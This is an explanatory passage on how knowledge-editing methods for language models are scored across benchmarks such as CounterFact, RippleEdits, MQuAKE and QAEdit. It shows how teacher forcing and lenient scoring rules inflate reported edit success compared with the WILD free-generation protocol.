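Yang and colleagues did the reverse and kept only questions that the model got wrong before the edit. This suits a test of whether an edit worked, because questions the model already answers as requested are little help in judging the editor. For facts that should survive an edit, the useful questions are the ones the model got right beforehand.

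### One edited model, three scores

In a hypothetical example, a researcher makes 100 edits, one at a time. After each edit, the researcher asks one question that combines the new fact with a second, unedited fact, then restores the model.

| Situation | Questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model knew the second fact, edit succeeded | 40 | 24 |
| Model knew the second fact, edit failed | 10 | 0 |
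| Model didn't know the second fact | 50 | 5 |

- **Keeping everything**, as CounterFact does, gives 29 correct answers out of 100, or 29 percent.
- **Keeping successful edits and known facts**, as RippleEdits does, gives 24 out of 40, or 60 percent.
- **Keeping facts that another model knew**, as MQuAKE does, might leave 60 questions: 30 from the first row (18 correct), 6 from the second (none correct) and 24 from the third (3 correct). The score is then 21 out of 60, or 35 percent.

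The 60 percent figure estimates how well the model uses an edit when it has everything it needs, while the 29 percent figure is closer to what a user would experience.

The RippleEdits rule can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second editor succeeds on only 10 of the 50 edits where the model knew the second fact, and the model then answers 8 of those 10 questions correctly. With the same 5 lucky answers, this editor scores 80 percent under the RippleEdits rule but 13 percent when every question counts. Reporting the share of successful edits next to the score would show the difference.

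### What each scoring rule forgives

An edit can pass CounterFact's two-object comparison even if the model would answer with something else. Unedited GPT-2 XL passes on 22.2 percent of records, but *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) reports a CounterFact success rate of 0.00 for the same model, presumably because the paper's scoring rule requires the model to produce the new answer.

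The preference for naturally flowing answers that Liu and colleagues identified can also affect the comparison, because a model may assign a high probability to "Institute of Technology" after "Massachusetts" whatever the question was.

RippleEdits lets the model write up to 20 tokens and counts the answer as correct if it contains any of the object's listed names. This accepts both "Rome" and "the city of Rome", but it also accepts a correct name followed by nonsense, or a list of guesses that includes a correct name. If a query has several correct objects, naming one is enough. An answer that describes the object correctly without using a listed name counts as wrong.

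MQuAKE asks each question in three wordings and counts the case as correct if the model gets any of them right. This forgives sensitivity to wording, which CounterFact's paraphrase score is meant to detect. The effect can be large. If a model has a chance p of answering each wording correctly, and the three results are independent, its chance of passing is

1 − (1 − p)³

If a model has a 20 percent chance of answering each of three wordings correctly, and the results are independent, it gets at least one right and passes 48.8 percent of the time. Real results are unlikely to be independent, since a model that has lost a fact will probably fail all three wordings. ROME's 7.4 percent on GPT-J could therefore mean that the model answered anywhere from 2.5 percent of the individual questions correctly (one wording per passed case) to 7.4 percent (all three wordings per passed case).

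Researchers don't always use a benchmark's own scoring rule. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* scores 200 MQuAKE cases by whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. A model can pass that test without giving the new answer, so the results aren't comparable with Zhong and colleagues' accuracy figures.

### QAEdit and the WILD protocol

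Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether editors could correct a model's mistakes on ordinary questions. Their dataset, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three existing collections: 3,610 from Natural Questions (searches typed into Google), 11,313 from TriviaQA (trivia questions) and 4,326 from SimpleQA (short factual questions that OpenAI designed to be difficult). The edits insert true answers. For example, one gives Horacio Coppola as the husband of the photographer Grete Stern.

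GPT-4 paraphrased each question and identified its subject, which editors such as ROME require. To test for side effects, Yang and colleagues added a random unrelated question from zsRE, so QAEdit shares zsRE's weakness on this test.

Keeping only the questions each model had failed left 12,715 for Llama 2, 10,213 for Mistral and 10,467 for Llama 3. All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

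They then compared the usual way of testing edits with their own protocol, WILD ("Without Intervention, Live Decoding"):

| Step | Usual procedure | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question alone | An instruction to answer, then the question |
| Writing the answer | The model receives the correct earlier tokens | The model continues from its own tokens |
| Ending the answer | At the length of the correct answer | When the model produces a stopping mark, such as a period |
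| Scoring | Share of tokens that match | Another language model judges the whole answer |

Supplying the correct tokens is called teacher forcing, a method taken from language model training. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The correct answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad", but the edited model's own answer is Beyoncé. Under teacher forcing, the model first predicts "Beyoncé", which is wrong. The test program then supplies "BC", and the model predicts "Jean". Given "BC Jean and", it predicts "Toby", and then "Gad". Three of the five words match, so the wrong answer scores 60 percent.

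Liu and colleagues found that this kind of score barely distinguishes answers that agree with the dataset from answers that don't. They asked an unedited Llama 3 model 2,000 of zsRE's unrelated questions. Under teacher forcing, the model matched 40.6 percent of the tokens when its own answer agreed with the dataset and 37.6 percent when it disagreed. Requiring an exact match was too strict, because the model wrote exactly the listed words in only 0.5 percent of the cases where its answer agreed.

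### From 96.8 to 38.5 percent

These are the success rates on Llama 2 after single edits, in percent:

| Editor | CounterFact, usual procedure | CounterFact, WILD | QAEdit, usual procedure | QAEdit, WILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 86.7 | 100.0 | 61.1 |
| ROME | 99.6 | 83.6 | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 99.7 | 79.7 | 92.9 | 55.2 |
| MEND | 99.7 | 47.8 | 94.2 | 33.3 |
| WISE | 99.9 | 52.1 | 99.8 | 21.6 |
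| GRACE | 99.8 | 1.3 | 98.3 | 1.2 |
| Average | 99.8 | 58.5 | 96.8 | 38.5 |

FT-M is a version of FT-L that trains on the whole answer. GRACE and WISE store edits in added components and leave the original weights unchanged.

Yang and colleagues say the scores fell from previously reported results, but they obtained the 96.8 percent average themselves by running the usual procedure on QAEdit. This makes the comparison stronger, because both results use the same model, editors and questions. The high average also shows that QAEdit being a harder dataset explains little of the drop.

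The 38.5 percent is an average across editors, and it would be 52.0 percent without GRACE and WISE. FT-M, ROME and MEMIT kept roughly 80 percent or more of their success on CounterFact under WILD, perhaps because CounterFact's answers are usually short.

### Supplied tokens and supplied length

Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most serious flaw, but it reveals both the earlier words of the answer and its length. They separated these two effects in a further experiment with 3,000 QAEdit questions on Llama 3. All the prompts below include the instruction to answer.

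| Editor | Correct tokens supplied, share of tokens matched | Own tokens, share of tokens matched | Cut at the correct length, judged | Model stops by itself, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 93.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 93.0 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 90.7 | 78.6 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| WISE | 83.8 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 10.8 |
| GRACE | 41.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Scores for FT-M, ROME and MEMIT fell by 8 to 14 points when the model no longer received the correct tokens, and by 17 to 23 points when it could run past the correct length and had to stop by itself. The difference was much greater without the instruction, with ROME losing 1.8 points from the first change and 47.6 from the second.

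Many of the failures therefore came after the model had given the right answer. In one, the target was "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model kept repeating his name. In another, the target was "April 1st" and the model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Both would pass under RippleEdits' rule, because the correct answer appears within the first 20 tokens. WILD's lower scores fairly measure how useful the output is, but a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the new fact is missing from the model.

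Making many consecutive edits lowered success more than any change in scoring did. After 1,000 consecutive edits on QAEdit, success under WILD averaged about 9 percent across the three models. FT-M reached 40.5 percent, while the other editors averaged less than 3 percent.

### The same edits under three rules

In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three newer editors by making 1,000 edits to Llama 3 with zsRE questions. They also scored the unedited model, a step that Yang and colleagues' filter makes unnecessary.

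| Model | Correct tokens supplied | Exact answer, written freely | Judged by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |

AlphaEdit's scores differ by up to 18 points across the three scoring rules, but its gain over the unedited model is about 50 points under two of them and 60 under the third. Much of the difference in its scores therefore comes from how well the unedited model already scored under each rule. RLEdit's gain varies more, since it is 48 points when the correct tokens are supplied but only 25 when a language model judges the answers.

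Gu and colleagues have doubts about judges too. Most answers in these datasets are shorter than five tokens, but judges often read outputs of up to 512 tokens. Their verdicts can also depend on how the instructions are worded.

Gu and colleagues therefore added a multiple-choice test that includes both the old and the new answer. The unedited model chose the new answer 33.7 percent of the time, compared with 79.4 percent after AlphaEdit, 41.9 percent after RLEdit and 37.3 percent after UltraEdit. They conclude that RLEdit and UltraEdit mostly taught the model to produce the right words. But showing the model the old answer may itself make that answer more likely, so the test also measures how well an edit holds up when the model is reminded of the old answer.

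### What papers report in 2026

Knowledge-editing papers still usually test on CounterFact and zsRE. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both for its main editing tests, with up to 20,000 edits, and checks general language ability separately. *DOW-KE* (2026), *KLOD* (2026) and *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) also use both datasets. Neither dataset's standard scores test facts connected to the edited one.

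Other papers do include them:

- *EngramEdit* (2026) adds MQuAKE to CounterFact and zsRE.
- *FisherEdit* (2026) uses 975 CounterFact records and 1,000 from the random subset of RippleEdits.
- *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses the corrected 3,000 MQuAKE cases. Its models include GPT-2 Large and Qwen2.5, although GPT-J's knowledge determined which facts are in the set.
- *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) uses MQuAKE-CF and reports 83.0 percent on questions that require the edited facts.

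These papers are a sample, but they show that tests of connected facts are now common without being standard.

Scoring has changed unevenly. *CrispEdit* (2026) follows WILD in all but one of its tables and allows answers of up to 40 tokens. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses freely written answers as a main measure. *HoReN* (2026) lets the model continue from its own tokens but still fixes the answer's length and gives credit for partial matches. Based on Yang and colleagues' evidence, the fixed length could hide many errors.

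"Efficacy on CounterFact" no longer has one meaning. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* counts an edit as successful only if the target is the model's most probable answer, whereas Meng and colleagues required only that the target be more probable than the true object.

### Which test supports which claim

| Claim about an edit | Test that can support it |
|---|---|
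| The new answer is now more probable than the old one | CounterFact's efficacy score, next to the unedited model's |
| The model gives the new answer when asked normally | QAEdit or CounterFact questions under WILD |
| The edit holds in other wordings | CounterFact's paraphrases, with each wording counted separately |
| Similar subjects are unaffected | CounterFact's neighborhood prompts, comparing all next-word probabilities before and after |
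| Mentioning the edited subject doesn't disturb other answers | CounterFact+, next to the unedited model's score |
| The subject's other facts are unaffected | RippleEdits' relation specificity, on facts the model knew |
| Nearby facts change as they should | RippleEdits' logical generalization and composition tests, where the edit determines the answer |
| The model can use the new fact in a longer chain | The repaired MQuAKE cases, on chains whose unedited facts the tested model knows |
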